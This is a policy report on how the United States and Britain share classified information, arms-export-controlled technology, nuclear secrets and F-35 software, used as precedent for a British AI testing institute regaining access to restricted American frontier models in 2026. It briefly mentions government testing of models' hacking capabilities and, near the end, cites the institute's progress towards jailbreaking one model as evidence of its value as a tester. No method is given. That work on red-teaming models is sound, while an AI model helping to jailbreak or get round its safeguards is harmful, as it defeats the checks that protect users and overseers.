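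Legion dropped the case after Anthropic's foreign customers got their access back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce therefore never had to defend its theory of remote access before a judge. It could use the same theory again, and a developer that received a letter would have to choose between obeying within hours and risking penalties while a court decided.

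If a court rejected the export theory, the government could try sanctions instead. The Treasury already forbids Americans to provide certain cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law protects the free flow of "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and this route has an even weaker legal basis than export control, according to Harvard Law Review. A 2019 emergency order on information technology, also discussed in Harvard Law Review, was designed for imports and concerns foreign adversaries, so it would be a strange tool to use against Britain.

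### Can the government classify a private model?

Classification gives the US government limited power over a private model. Under the basic rules, which President Obama set in Executive Order 13526 in 2009, an official can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it. A model that a company trained for its own customers does not meet this condition, however dangerous it is.

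The US government could classify a model that a developer built for it under contract, or a version trained on secret documents. AISI would then need the government's permission to see either. But the ordinary commercial model would remain unclassified, and the developer could still show it to AISI.

Officials can also classify their own work on a private model, including the questions they ask it, the benchmarks they use to score it and the conclusions they reach. If CAISI found in a classified test that a model could break into a particular military system, the developer might learn of this through cleared employees but could not tell AISI without permission. AISI would have to discover the problem itself, and it might not have a suitable test.

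### What does the June executive order change?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required several agencies to do two things within 60 days, by 1 August.

The first was to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, uses it to decide, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the European Union publishes its criteria for deciding which models need extra scrutiny. Under the American system, an allied institute may not know where the threshold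 is or why a model crossed it.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". This period therefore comes before the first outside organisations get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners.

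This scheme is voluntary, although some reports have called it mandatory. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority to require a licence or permit to release a model. Nothing in the text forbids a developer from giving AISI a model during the 30 days. The framework provides for confidentiality and limits on use to protect the developer's model while the government has it. These could affect AISI indirectly by preventing CAISI from sharing what it had learned about a model unless the developer agreed.

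The order does not mention allied governments. It says that trusted partners should get early access to models to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and it does not require those partners to be American. Officials and a developer could therefore agree to include AISI. AISI would then have a recognised place in the process, but it might have to wait until the American government had finished its 30 days.

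This is close to what the White House asked of OpenAI and Anthropic in September. The request reportedly came from the office of the National Cyber Director, who is one of the officials the agencies had to consult about the framework. It is unclear whether the request was made under the framework or was a separate policy. The order does not require the agencies to publish the framework's terms, so an ally may have to ask American officials or developers for them.

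The scheme may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the review periods and the special tier of trusted partners could become something companies feel they have to accept. Kessler gave them reason to feel that way in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported. Section 5(a) of the executive order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so the order does not prevent him from using those tools.

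## How do allies give each other's cleared staff access to classified information?

The United States has shared military secrets with Britain for decades without giving any British official a right to see them. A British security clearance only makes a person eligible for access. The American government still decides which documents, or categories of documents, to share with Britain.

Suppose the US Army has written a SECRET report on how hackers could break into a military radio that British troops also use. An engineer who protects the British radios at the British Ministry of Defence wants to read the report. Before she can, Britain must have promised to protect American secrets, an American official must approve the release, and the British government must vouch for her.

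### What have the two governments promised?

Britain and the United States signed a general security agreement on 14 April 1961, a treaty-level commitment to protect each other's classified information to an agreed standard. The text was still classified in March 2000, when a member of Parliament asked for a copy. The defence minister John Spellar replied that both governments would first have to agree to declassify it, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament.

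An undated US Government note on arms-export rules confirms that people with suitable British clearances may receive classified American defence equipment and technical data under the 1961 agreement. The Americans therefore rely on Britain's vetting of the engineer. The two countries' later treaty on joint projects, published by the UK Government, applies the 1961 rules "as amended", including a 1984 annex on industrial security, to any classified material exchanged under it. The negotiators did not have to write new security rules for those projects.

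According to section 117.19 of title 32 in the eCFR, the online edition of the American federal regulations, such agreements generally require each government to give the other's secrets substantially the same protection as the other does. They also limit how the recipient uses the information and whether it may pass it on. But they do not commit either government to share anything, nor do they authorise anyone to release a document. The 1961 agreement covers how Britain would treat the radio report if it received it.

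The agreement probably covers more than military information. American agreements made before 1970 generally cover all classified information, while most later ones cover only military information. Britain makes a similar distinction. According to the UK Government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020), general security agreements are binding treaties that the Cabinet Office negotiates for every department. The Ministry of Defence also makes its own arrangements, which cover only defence secrets and are often memoranda of understanding.

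### Who decides whether Britain may see the report?

A foreign disclosure decision is a government's decision to let a particular foreign government see particular classified information that it owns. For military information, American officials follow the National Disclosure Policy. Parts of that policy are secret, but the US Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), known as Directive 5230.11, sets out the main tests. According to the US Department of War's *DoW Directives*, the Pentagon reissued the directive in November 2023 and did not make the new text public, so the current wording may differ from the 1992 version.

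Under the 1992 version, the official who decides must represent the part of the Pentagon that produced the information, which for the radio report is the Army. The disclosure has to pass five tests:

- It must be consistent with American foreign policy towards the recipient. For example, the information might support a shared defence goal.
- It must be consistent with American military security. Officials consider how much damage a leak would do to the American position in military technology.
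- The recipient must protect the information substantially as well as the United States does. A general security agreement is evidence that it intends to. Embassy reports, CIA assessments and visits by American inspectors help to establish whether it can.
- The United States must gain at least as much as the information is worth. It might receive other information in return, or benefit from having a stronger ally.
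- The disclosure must contain only what its purpose requires. A government that is buying a weapon needs to know how to operate it, but not how to manufacture it.

The radio report would have a good chance of passing. American troops talk to British troops over these radios, so a weakness on the British side endangers both. If the report also described how the Army breaks into other countries' radios, the fifth test would require officials to remove that part. The fourth test is harder for a close ally than it looks, because good relations alone are not normally a sufficient benefit. Britain would have to explain what the United States gains from this particular disclosure.

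The policy also caps the classification level that officials may release to each country in each category of information. The directive has eight categories, including equipment already in service, research and development, production methods and military intelligence. A country could receive SECRET information about a radio in service but nothing classified about a successor still in development.

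The Pentagon can authorize disclosures in advance by sending a subordinate command a letter that lists what the command may disclose to a given country, in what form, and what it must withhold. If the letter covered weaknesses in shared radios, the command could release reports on them without asking each time. The United States still decides what to share, and the Pentagon can limit the authority it delegates.

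### Who can make an exception?

A release that fails one of the tests or exceeds the ceiling needs an exception. Only the Secretary of Defense and the Deputy Secretary have original authority to grant one. The Secretary has delegated this authority to the National Military Information Disclosure Policy Committee, whose members include the State Department and the armed services. The Army could ask for an exception for the radio report but could not grant one itself.

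Under the directive, the applicant must cite high-level policy decisions and discuss the damage a leak would do. If technology is involved, the applicant must also consider whether the recipient could copy it and whether other countries already have it. It is not enough to write that the recipient cooperates with the United States, or that it has received secrets before without any sign of a leak. The committee should have ten full working days to consider the case. It can allow a single briefing or a continuing exception, which it reviews every year.

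These rules are looser in wartime. When fighting has begun or is imminent, a senior American commander may share information classified up to TOP SECRET with a participating ally if their joint operations require it. The commander reports the disclosure, and officials in Washington can then limit further disclosures.

In peacetime, the directive forbids American officials to give the British a false impression that the United States is ready to share classified information. Officials need approval before making a proposal that could eventually lead to disclosure, and they may not make or imply a commitment in the meantime. So an Army officer who thinks the British engineer should have the report can't promise it to her.

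The UK Government's guidance on sharing classified information requires that there is a demonstrable business need, the recipient needs to know, the originator consents, the partner is willing and able to protect the material, and security measures are agreed. Unlike the American tests, these conditions do not include a benefit equal to the value of the information.

### Can an ally test secret equipment?

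The directive has a separate rule for allies that want to test classified American equipment. This rule is the closest precedent in these documents for what AISI does, although it covers military equipment rather than commercial AI models.

Before an ally can test an American item, the Pentagon must approve the item for disclosure to that country. The test normally takes place at an American installation or under other strict American control. An ally can take a single item away and test it under its own security only if further conditions hold. The test must not reveal technology that the United States would refuse to license for manufacture in that country, and the United States must be willing to sell the item there. The release must bring the United States a clear advantage, such as lower development costs or a useful exchange of technical information. The civilian head of the military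 department concerned must approve the arrangement, and the two sides need a written agreement with security controls.

The rule makes access much easier when the owner keeps control of the item. But even a test on an American base requires a prior decision to let the ally learn about the equipment.

### What does the British engineer need?

Once the Army has approved the release to Britain, the British government has to show that this engineer is a suitable recipient. The UK Government's guidance describes two levels of vetting for access to foreign classified information. The engineer needs a Security Check, which allows access up to SECRET. The other level, Developed Vetting, is more intrusive and allows access up to TOP SECRET.

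British officials will vet someone for international work only if that person has a confirmed need for access and Britain has agreed, under a treaty or other arrangement, to consider vetting. A department that wanted a pool of staff ready to read foreign classified information would first have to establish that need, because officials do not vet people in case they need access later.

The engineer's nationality also affects what she can see. A British citizen who also holds another nationality can usually see a partner's secrets without the partner's approval, provided she has no conflict of loyalty. If the engineer were only Australian, Britain would usually need written American approval before showing her the report. According to the guidance, access to TOP SECRET material will probably be strictly limited to people who hold only the nationality of one of the two countries. Some cleared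 members of a technical team that recruits internationally might therefore be unable to work on a particular project.

The British government then sends a security assurance, a written statement that she has the necessary clearance, that her government approves her access, and that she will follow any security requirements the Americans specify. The Pentagon's directive forbids disclosure to a foreigner before the responsible American official has received this assurance.

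She also has to need the report for her work, as with her own country's secrets. Britain's agreement with France, published by the UK Government, is typical in requiring the recipient to restrict access to people who have a need to know and, above the lowest level of classification, a clearance.

### How does the report travel, and what happens if it leaks?

DCSA's *International Transfers*, a guide by the American agency that supervises security at defence contractors, explains that classified material must move through channels that both governments have approved. The Army therefore can't email the report directly to the engineer. Instead, each government appoints a representative to hand over or receive it. When the material comes from a company, the two representatives keep an unbroken chain of receipts from the company to the final recipient.

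In Britain, the report has to be kept in suitable premises. The UK Government's *UK US Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020), guidance on a separate arms-trade treaty, explains that the British department concerned accredits its own buildings under the general security agreement. The Americans do not have to certify each office, but they can consider British security when they next decide what to share.

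Under the UK Government's guidance on classified exchanges, staff keep a SECRET paper in an approved security container or a storage area with extra controls, and carry it between offices in a sealed envelope that shows tampering. They may copy it only as much as an official purpose requires. To send it electronically, they need an accredited system or approved encryption. When they no longer need the paper, a cleared person destroys it in front of a cleared witness.

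Britain may use the report only for the purpose for which the Army supplied it. If the engineer wanted to use it to design a new British radio for export, she would need American permission, even though she had already read it.

If she lost it, her department would have to investigate and report any suspected compromise to the UK National Security Authority. The Government Security Group's *Exchanging classified information internationally* describes this authority as the part of the Cabinet Office that sets policy for exchanging secrets with other countries. Deliberately leaking it could be a crime under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which prohibits damaging disclosures of confidential information obtained from another state.

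The United States would assess the loss itself. Under Directive 5230.11, the part of the Pentagon that produced the information studies the damage, and the disclosure committee receives an evaluation of whether the national policy should change. A serious loss in one British office could therefore make it harder for other British officials to get access to classified American information.

### How does intelligence sharing differ?

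The Pentagon's tests do not cover national intelligence, which the Director of National Intelligence controls. Britain has a much stronger position there, at least for signals intelligence, the interception and decoding of communications. Under the UKUSA agreement of 1946, Britain and the United States share this work without restriction unless they agree to exclude something, and they promised to keep exclusions to an absolute minimum. The agreement covers intercepted messages, codebreaking, translation and knowledge of how foreign communications systems work. It became the core of the Five Eyes after Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956.

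An American official has to justify sharing the Army's radio report under the disclosure policy, whereas under UKUSA someone has to justify withholding an intercept. This makes a large difference in practice, because an overworked official who does nothing will withhold the report and share the intercept.

Even so, an individual British analyst can't read everything. American agencies mark many intelligence reports to show which countries may receive them. "REL TO USA, GBR" means the originating agency has approved release to Britain, and "NOFORN" means no foreigner may see the report. An analyst with the highest British clearance still can't read a NOFORN report unless the agency changes its decision. Some of the most sensitive material is also held in compartments, which are open only to named people who have been briefed on the source or method involved.

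Under originator control, a recipient may not pass on shared information or put it to a new use without the consent of the government it came from. American agencies also apply a version of this rule among themselves, using the marking "ORCON".

Under an early arrangement between Britain and the United States, published by the US State Department, each country had to ask the other before giving a third country military information that came from the other or from both jointly. Each could freely share information that was entirely its own. But Britain and Canada could exchange some classified military information without asking the United States first, because Britain had special defence needs within the Commonwealth.

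The Canadian exception shows that consent can be given in advance under originator control. Two governments can agree that certain information may go to a named third country, so their officials do not have to request approval for each document. Without such an agreement, if the British engineer copied a paragraph from the Army report into her own paper, she would need American approval to send that paragraph to France. Removing the paragraph might not be enough if her conclusions still revealed what it contained.

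### What can visiting and embedded staff see?

Allies also send people to work inside each other's organisations. A liaison officer represents his own government at the host's headquarters. An exchange officer fills a job in the host organisation and works for its managers. Other staff join the office that runs a joint project, such as developing a weapon that both countries will buy.

These postings put foreigners physically close to American secrets but don't expand what they may see. The US Department of Defense's directive on visits and assignments (2005), still on the Pentagon's list of current directives, limits foreign staff to information that national policy allows the United States to release to their governments. It also forbids exceptions to accommodate a posting. If a job requires secrets that Britain may not have, the Pentagon can't give a British exchange officer special access,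 so it has to change the job or choose an American.

A request to host a liaison officer must include a letter setting out what the host may disclose. The host also appoints a contact officer who knows the rules. The contact officer's job is awkward because a British officer may work in an American team for years without being allowed to see some of the documents his colleagues use.

This arrangement still has advantages over sending documents to London. The visitor can ask questions, watch the work and learn which reports are worth requesting, while the American host keeps the material. AISI and its American counterpart planned staff exchanges in their 2024 memorandum, but a Pentagon directive would not automatically govern a posting at a civilian institute such as CAISI.

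### What if a private company holds the secrets?

Private companies that build weapons or software for the government hold much of America's classified information. Section 117.19 governs how these contractors deal with foreigners. A contractor needs government authorization to show a British engineer a government secret, even if it trusts her and knows she has a clearance. The same rule covers government information that is unclassified but not public.

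The contractor usually has to consider two permissions, one to disclose the classified information and one to export it. An export licence can sometimes serve as the disclosure authorisation, but not the reverse. A contractor with permission to disclose classified information in a proposal to a foreign customer must still get authority to export it.

If the engineer wants to visit the company that makes the radio, her government sends a request, normally through its embassy. The American agency responsible can respond in three ways:

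- If it approves the visit, it tells the company what it may disclose and at what level. The company can still refuse to host her.
- If it refuses the disclosure, the company may invite her anyway but may show her only information that is already public.
- If the visit does not support an American government programme, the agency declines to decide. The company may then go ahead if it has an export authorisation for the information and the British government has supplied a security assurance.

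The last possibility gives companies some room to pursue their own business with foreign governments. They still can't use it to avoid export controls.

During the visit, the company must keep control of the classified material. It must not tell the engineer how much access the government has approved or what limits it has imposed. She could therefore leave without knowing whether the company had nothing more to say about a weakness or was forbidden to discuss it, which would make it much harder to judge whether a system was safe.

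A long assignment is harder to arrange than a short visit. Section 117.19 allows long assignments only if they are essential to a contract or government agreement, such as a joint programme. The company normally needs a technology control plan, written procedures for keeping visitors away from export-controlled information they have no permission to see. Companies also need such a plan for foreigners they employ, unless the agency supervising their security considers existing procedures good enough.

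The rules also protect foreign governments' secrets. If Britain gives an American contractor a classified document, the contractor must store it separately from other material. The contractor needs Britain's written consent to show the document to people from a third country or to use it for a new purpose. A British company needs its own government's approval before giving classified material to any foreign entity, even when the transfer happens inside Britain, according to the UK Government's *Form 680 policy and guidance*.

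### Which allies have these agreements?

The United States does not publish a full list of its general security agreements because some of the other governments asked it to keep theirs confidential. Britain is more open, and in March 2020 it listed agreements with Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Luxembourg, Poland and Spain. That list left out the 1961 agreement with the United States, which other British guidance from the same month cites. Britain has since added a treaty with Hungary, published as *UK Hungary Agreement Protection Classified Information* (UK Government, 2026).

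Australia and Canada have narrower published arrangements with Britain than Luxembourg, which has a full general security agreement. *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2024), a list of British guidance for contractors, includes a 2018 notice on defence secrets exchanged with Australia and a 2020 notice on industrial security with Canada. Yet both countries belong to the Five Eyes and presumably receive far more British intelligence than Luxembourg does. How much two countries share therefore depends less on the type of agreement than on the disclosure decisions made under it, and governments mostly keep those decisions secret.

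Some partners also demand more oversight than others. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Classified Information with the EU* (2021), as a condition of access, British contractors must keep EU documents classified CONFIDENTIAL or above in a register for as long as the documents exist, and EU officials can ask to inspect the register.

Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, three of Britain's partners in the international network of AI testing bodies, were not on the 2020 list. They may have unpublished or more recent agreements with Britain, but anyone planning to share classified test results across the whole network could not assume that every member has one.

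## How do allies share controlled weapons technology and nuclear secrets?

A general security agreement sets out how Britain must guard American secrets, but it does not permit American companies to export weapons or their designs, and a separate law governs nuclear secrets. Britain has overcome these restrictions through three arrangements that each took years to negotiate: a standing exemption from American arms-export licensing, a treaty on nuclear weapons, and a share in a Florida laboratory where British staff adapt the F-35 fighter to their own needs.

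### How does the AUKUS exemption work?

The State Department controls arms exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These cover the items on the US Munitions List, technical data about them, and defence services such as training or engineering help. Before September 2024, an American company that wanted to send design data for a military vehicle to a supplier in Bristol usually had to apply for a licence.

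US restrictions on arms transfers were a problem for AUKUS, a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Under AUKUS, Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines, and the three countries plan to develop advanced military technology together, which requires their engineers to exchange controlled data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), Congress responded in its defence act for 2024 by requiring the President to exempt most commercial arms transfers among the three countries once he had certified that Australia and Britain had adequate export controls. The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that they did. The exemption took effect at the start of September, almost three years after the partnership began.

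The American vehicle company can now send the data without a licence if the transfer meets the conditions in the eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*:

- Both sides must be eligible. The American company must have registered with the State Department, and the Bristol supplier must be an authorised user, which means that it has approval in advance to receive controlled defence technology without a separate licence each time.
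- The data must stay within the three countries.
- The technology must not appear on the Excluded Technology List, which names what still needs a licence.
- The transfer must not exceed a cap on its value or involve manufacturing major military equipment abroad.

The State Department kept the cap because the law required it to notify Congress of large arms exports. Congress dropped that requirement for exempt transfers in its defence act for 2026, but the regulation still contained the cap in June 2026.

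A company becomes an authorised user by signing compliance terms and passing vetting that the governments run jointly. The State Department wrote British and Australian national government departments into the rule in December 2025, so they do not have to enrol. AISI belongs to a British department, so it could already receive exempt weapons technology. This does not help it get access to commercial AI models, which are not on the Munitions List, but it shows that American rules can make an ally's whole national government eligible without separate approval for each office.

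The exemption can also cover classified items, but it removes only the need for an arms-export licence. A company sending classified data must still follow the security rules for contractors.

American control continues after delivery. If the Bristol supplier uses the data to build a component, it needs American authorisation to send that component to France. A deal also loses the exemption if any party to it is ineligible, so a British company would need another form of permission to bring in an unenrolled subcontractor.

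### What does the exemption leave out?

The Excluded Technology List covers some of the technology the partners most want to share. It includes certain data about submersible vessels, although submarines are the main purpose of AUKUS. One company complained that excluding this data would disrupt both halves of the partnership. The State Department replied in its final rule (Federal Register, 2025) that it needed to keep reviewing such transfers to protect critical technologies.

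The department also refused to narrow the list's entry on missile technology, because exporters would then have to judge for themselves whether a part was for use in a rocket. An official can catch a mistake in a licence application before the part leaves the country, but a company that wrongly relies on an exemption sends the part without that check. An exemption that depended on how dangerous an AI model was would raise the same difficulty, since the developer might not know until someone had tested it.

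The list can restrict American advice about an ally's own secrets. A company asked the State Department about a case in which the Australian defence ministry hires an American firm to advise on a classified electronic system, using only information that Australia supplies. The department answered that a classified service of this kind would still need a licence, because it wants to control the use of American expertise as well as American equipment. It added that a service is not classified merely because it involves classified information.

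Even so, the State Department estimates that the exemption covers most licensing requests. It compared three months of requests for Britain and Australia with the list and found that about 18% would be ineligible. It processed those in an average of 16.6 days. More than 700 British and Australian organisations had enrolled by the end of 2025.

These figures do not show how much trade the exemption has freed, because the rule gives no number or value for the transfers made under it. In February 2026 senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters confirming that they wanted to make the most of the available exemptions, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026). This suggests that not everyone eligible was already using them. A State Department official told Congress in 2023 that the vast majority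 of American arms trade with Australia went through government-to-government sales, which the exemption does not cover.

Companies told the State Department that enrolment was slow, burdensome and inconsistent between countries, and that British firms did not understand the process. Companies also had to check each partner's name by hand against an online list. The three governments keep separate lists of excluded technology, which do not match. In response, the department simplified the enrolment terms, but said the lists could never match perfectly because each country has different export laws. An undated article in Airforce Technology also complained that applications took time and that only a limited number of companies were exempt.

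### What did Britain and Australia have to change?

Congress made the exemption conditional on Britain and Australia having export controls "at least comparable" to the American ones. Otherwise, a hostile government could have acquired American technology through whichever partner had the weakest rules. Australia tightened its law in 2024. One change made it an offence to supply controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit, which closely resembles the American rule on deemed exports.

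Britain and Australia also had to loosen their own export controls. Britain published an open general licence, which exporters can use without applying individually, and Australia created a national exemption, according to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*.

Britain had already tried another route, a defence trade treaty it signed with the United States in 2007. The treaty entered into force on 13 April 2012, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of the Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2013), and exempted some transfers to an approved community of British users. It probably did not solve the problem, since Congress created a second exemption a decade later.

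Canada has had an exemption for much longer, but it covers only certain unclassified items. Canadian companies also lost some of this access for about two years because of violations in which most of them presumably had no part. In April 1999 the State Department removed several kinds of weapons from the exemption, citing unauthorised exports and re-exports of American arms. Canada agreed that October to improve its controls, and after it did, the department significantly expanded the exemption again in 2001.

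The AUKUS exemption is harder to withdraw because a statute requires the President to grant it. The State Department can still narrow it by adding items to the Excluded Technology List.

The Commerce Department relaxed its own export controls for Britain and Australia in parallel. In April 2024 it dropped most of the remaining licence requirements for listed items going to either country, which put both in nearly the same position as Canada. *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* (Hinnen, Nagele and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as part of the same effort to remove obstacles to trade.

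This easing matters more to AISI than the arms exemption does, because the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it did not protect Britain in June 2026, because Lutnick acted by letter instead of through the control list. An exemption for AI testing would have to cover such letters explicitly, or the Commerce Department could quickly override it by letter.

### How did Britain regain access to American nuclear secrets?

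British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec in 1943 to pool their countries' work, and a British team joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos. The agreement was secret and did not bind Congress, few of whose members knew about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act imposed strict secrecy on information about atomic weapons and effectively ended exchanges with every other country, including Britain.

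The US Atomic Energy Act created a category of secrets called restricted data, which covers the design and manufacture of atomic weapons. This information is secret from the moment someone produces it, even at a private company. Ordinary classification, by contrast, does not cover an AI model that a company trained for its own customers. Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI.

Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1954 Congress allowed some exchange of nuclear information with allies, but not of the details needed to design a weapon. It changed its mind after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, which made American officials keener to pool scientific work with allies. President Eisenhower asked for a new law and signed it on 2 July 1958. Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement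 the next day, about twelve years after the original act.

Under section 144(c) of the amended act, the United States may share weapon designs only if the President finds that doing so will promote American security and will not create an unreasonable risk. The other country must be making substantial contributions to the common defence under an international arrangement, and it must need the information to improve its own weapons. It must also have made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The agreement must go before Congress, which can object.

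The congressional committee responsible for the law explained that a country had made substantial progress only if it had its own weapons laboratories, factories and test site, and could make a variety of weapons. Theoretical knowledge and a few test explosions were not enough. Britain qualified, but France, which did not test a bomb until 1960, did not.

This condition limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because American help could improve an existing arsenal but not create a new one. It also meant the United States could expect to learn something in return. But, perversely, an ally had to build its own bomb at great expense before the United States would help it build a better one.

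Soon after the exchange began, Britain produced its own version of an American hydrogen bomb warhead. Scientists from the British weapons establishment at Aldermaston still exchange reports and visits with Los Alamos and the other American weapons laboratories. They also meet their American colleagues in joint working groups, each with an agreed subject, such as warhead electronics. An American government body reviews atomic information before its release, so a British scientist in one working group cannot simply ask an American friend about another group's subject.

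The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says the agreement has saved Britain a lot of money while leaving its nuclear force operationally independent. The agreement covers information, nuclear material, submarine propulsion and the transfer of non-nuclear parts to Britain. It does not allow either country to give the other a complete nuclear weapon or control over one.

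The United States and the United Kingdom amended their Mutual Defense Agreement on 25 July 2024. The main change removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). Before that, the two countries had to renew those provisions, most recently every ten years. The amendment also made the rules on submarine propulsion reciprocal and updated the protection that shared information would keep if the agreement ended. That protection matters to a government deciding whether to share a secret, because it cannot take the secret back if relations worsen.

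Campaigners against nuclear weapons objected to the lack of an end date. London CND's *Mutual Defence Agreement becomes a permanent nuclear pact* quotes Kate Hudson, the campaign's general secretary, as saying that Parliament was losing even its small share of responsibility for the policy. Renewals had given legislators a regular occasion to debate it, and either government could have let part of the exchange lapse at each deadline.

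### Why did Britain want the F-35's source code?

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter built by a group of companies led by Lockheed Martin. Britain was the leading foreign partner in its development. It committed $2 billion in 2001 and gained a say in the design, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Unclear for take-off?* (2017).

More than 8 million lines of code run the aircraft's radar, communications, flight controls and weapons. A country without the source code can fly the aircraft but cannot rewrite this software, so it depends on the American-led programme to add its own missile or correct a fault.

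Britain wanted what it called operational sovereignty over its F-35s, the ability to operate and maintain them as it chose. The dispute was public by December 2005, when some observers feared Britain would pull out of the project, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009). In March 2006 the defence procurement minister, Lord Drayson, took Britain's case to Congress. British and Australian officials said their countries would not join the next phase of the programme without guaranteed access to the technology they needed, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*.

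In July 2006 the two governments signed a statement of principles on how Britain would achieve operational sovereignty. Defense Industry Daily reported that classified annexes were to specify what this meant for particular technologies. But in November 2009 Jon Schreiber, the programme's head of international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not give the source code to any partner.

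*US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010) treats this as reopening a dispute that the president and prime minister had settled. It warns that other countries would wonder what to expect if the United States treated its closest ally this way. But the 2006 statement may never have promised the code itself. The Ministry of Defence responded in December 2009 that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of receiving the rest.

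American officials had at least two reasons to refuse Britain the F-35's source code. The Pentagon had a policy of never sharing source code for any American weapon, according to *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs* (Tortorano, 2015). An observer quoted in DoDBuzz's *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) said the United States also worried that citizens of other European countries who worked for the British might see the code. A good relationship between the two governments could not resolve that concern.

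### What can British staff change and inspect?

Tortorano reports that in October 2014 the head of the F-35 programme announced a compromise that would give groups of partner countries their own facilities for programming mission data. Britain, Australia and Canada share one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, next to the American laboratory.

The F-35's software uses mission data, a reference library that describes the radars, missiles and aircraft a pilot might meet in a particular region. Changing the library changes what the F-35 recognises without changing the software.

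Justin Bronk, of the British defence think tank RUSI, described how specialists update the F-35's mission data in evidence to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025). If a Russian air-defence radar starts sending pulses in a new pattern, an intelligence aircraft records the signal, and specialists pick it out from a huge amount of other data. They work out which radar it came from and whether it is a decoy. Programmers then add it to the mission data so that an F-35 can warn its pilot and, ideally, jam that radar.

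By June 2018, twelve years after Drayson's testimony, British and Australian staff were producing mission data in temporary premises at Eglin, according to AIN's *UK/Australia F-35 Software Lab Opens* (2020). The $200 million laboratory officially opened in February 2020 with more than 100 staff, including Lockheed Martin employees, according to AviationPros' *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB* (2020). A British officer was in command. Canada had left while it reconsidered buying the aircraft, and its first two officers arrived in 2024, as King reports in *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team*.

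The staff can write their own mission data and electronic-warfare files and check that they work. Bronk told the Lords that Britain and Australia can do this significantly more than other partners. Norway and Italy have their own laboratory at Eglin, but with less access.

Bronk did not say whether British staff can read any of the aircraft's source code. In 2009 the United States refused to share the code with any partner, and it does not appear to have reversed that decision publicly. The compromise let partners adapt the aircraft without the code, so British staff probably work with the main flight software as a finished product. But the 2006 annexes are secret, and Britain may have received parts of the code under unpublished terms.

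Britain can still test how the aircraft behaves. Bronk said Britain runs its own operational tests when the aircraft arrive, on top of exhaustive American testing. These tests can expose faults that appear in flight, but they are much less useful for finding a flaw that shows up only in circumstances nobody has tried. A programmer might notice such a flaw by reading the code.

In 2017, *The Times* reported that Britain would be unable to independently test the security of ALIS, the software that manages the F-35's maintenance and mission records. A Lockheed Martin executive told the House of Commons Defence Committee that he knew of no constraints on Britain's freedom to stress-test and modify the software. Another said that Britain had "sovereign ownership" of ALIS on its own aircraft and ships.

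In later written evidence, Lockheed Martin described narrower rights for Britain. The company would keep the intellectual property, and Britain would have full use of the software and its technical data to operate its own aircraft. The US government had an unlimited licence to use such data for any purpose, including giving it to other countries or to competitors. The committee asked whether this covered data about British aircraft. It accepted assurances that ALIS had been rigorously tested for security, but its report cites no independent British test of the software.

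Britain also still depends on American support. In December 2025 a defence minister told Parliament that Britain could operate its F-35s when and where it chose, according to the Ministry of Defence's *F-35 Aircraft* (2025). Bronk had found no evidence of a switch that would let the United States remotely disable the aircraft. But he said Britain could eventually find it very difficult to keep its fleet flying if the Americans cut off the maintenance software. He thought this risk was a poor guide to defence policy, because Britain relies on the United States for so much else that it could not fight a serious war against American wishes anyway.

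### What would an AI tester need to copy from these cases?

Britain had to offer something each time. It brought a working weapons programme to the nuclear exchange, and money and technical expertise to the F-35. Bronk attributes Britain's continuing access at Eglin partly to American respect for British security standards and skill in analysing electronic signals. Similarly, AISI's best argument for access is that it can find things American testers might miss. Results like its progress towards a jailbreak of Fable 5 would support this argument.

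An agreement on AI testing might be easier to start than the nuclear or AUKUS arrangements, because no American statute specifically bars an allied institute from examining a commercial model. The President could probably allow testing without asking Congress, but he or his successor could also stop it that way, as happened to Britain's access in June 2026. A law like the one behind the AUKUS exemption would make AISI's access more secure, but it would take longer to negotiate and would probably come with a list of excluded models. If that list resembled the one for weapons, it might well exclude the models that AISI most needed to test.

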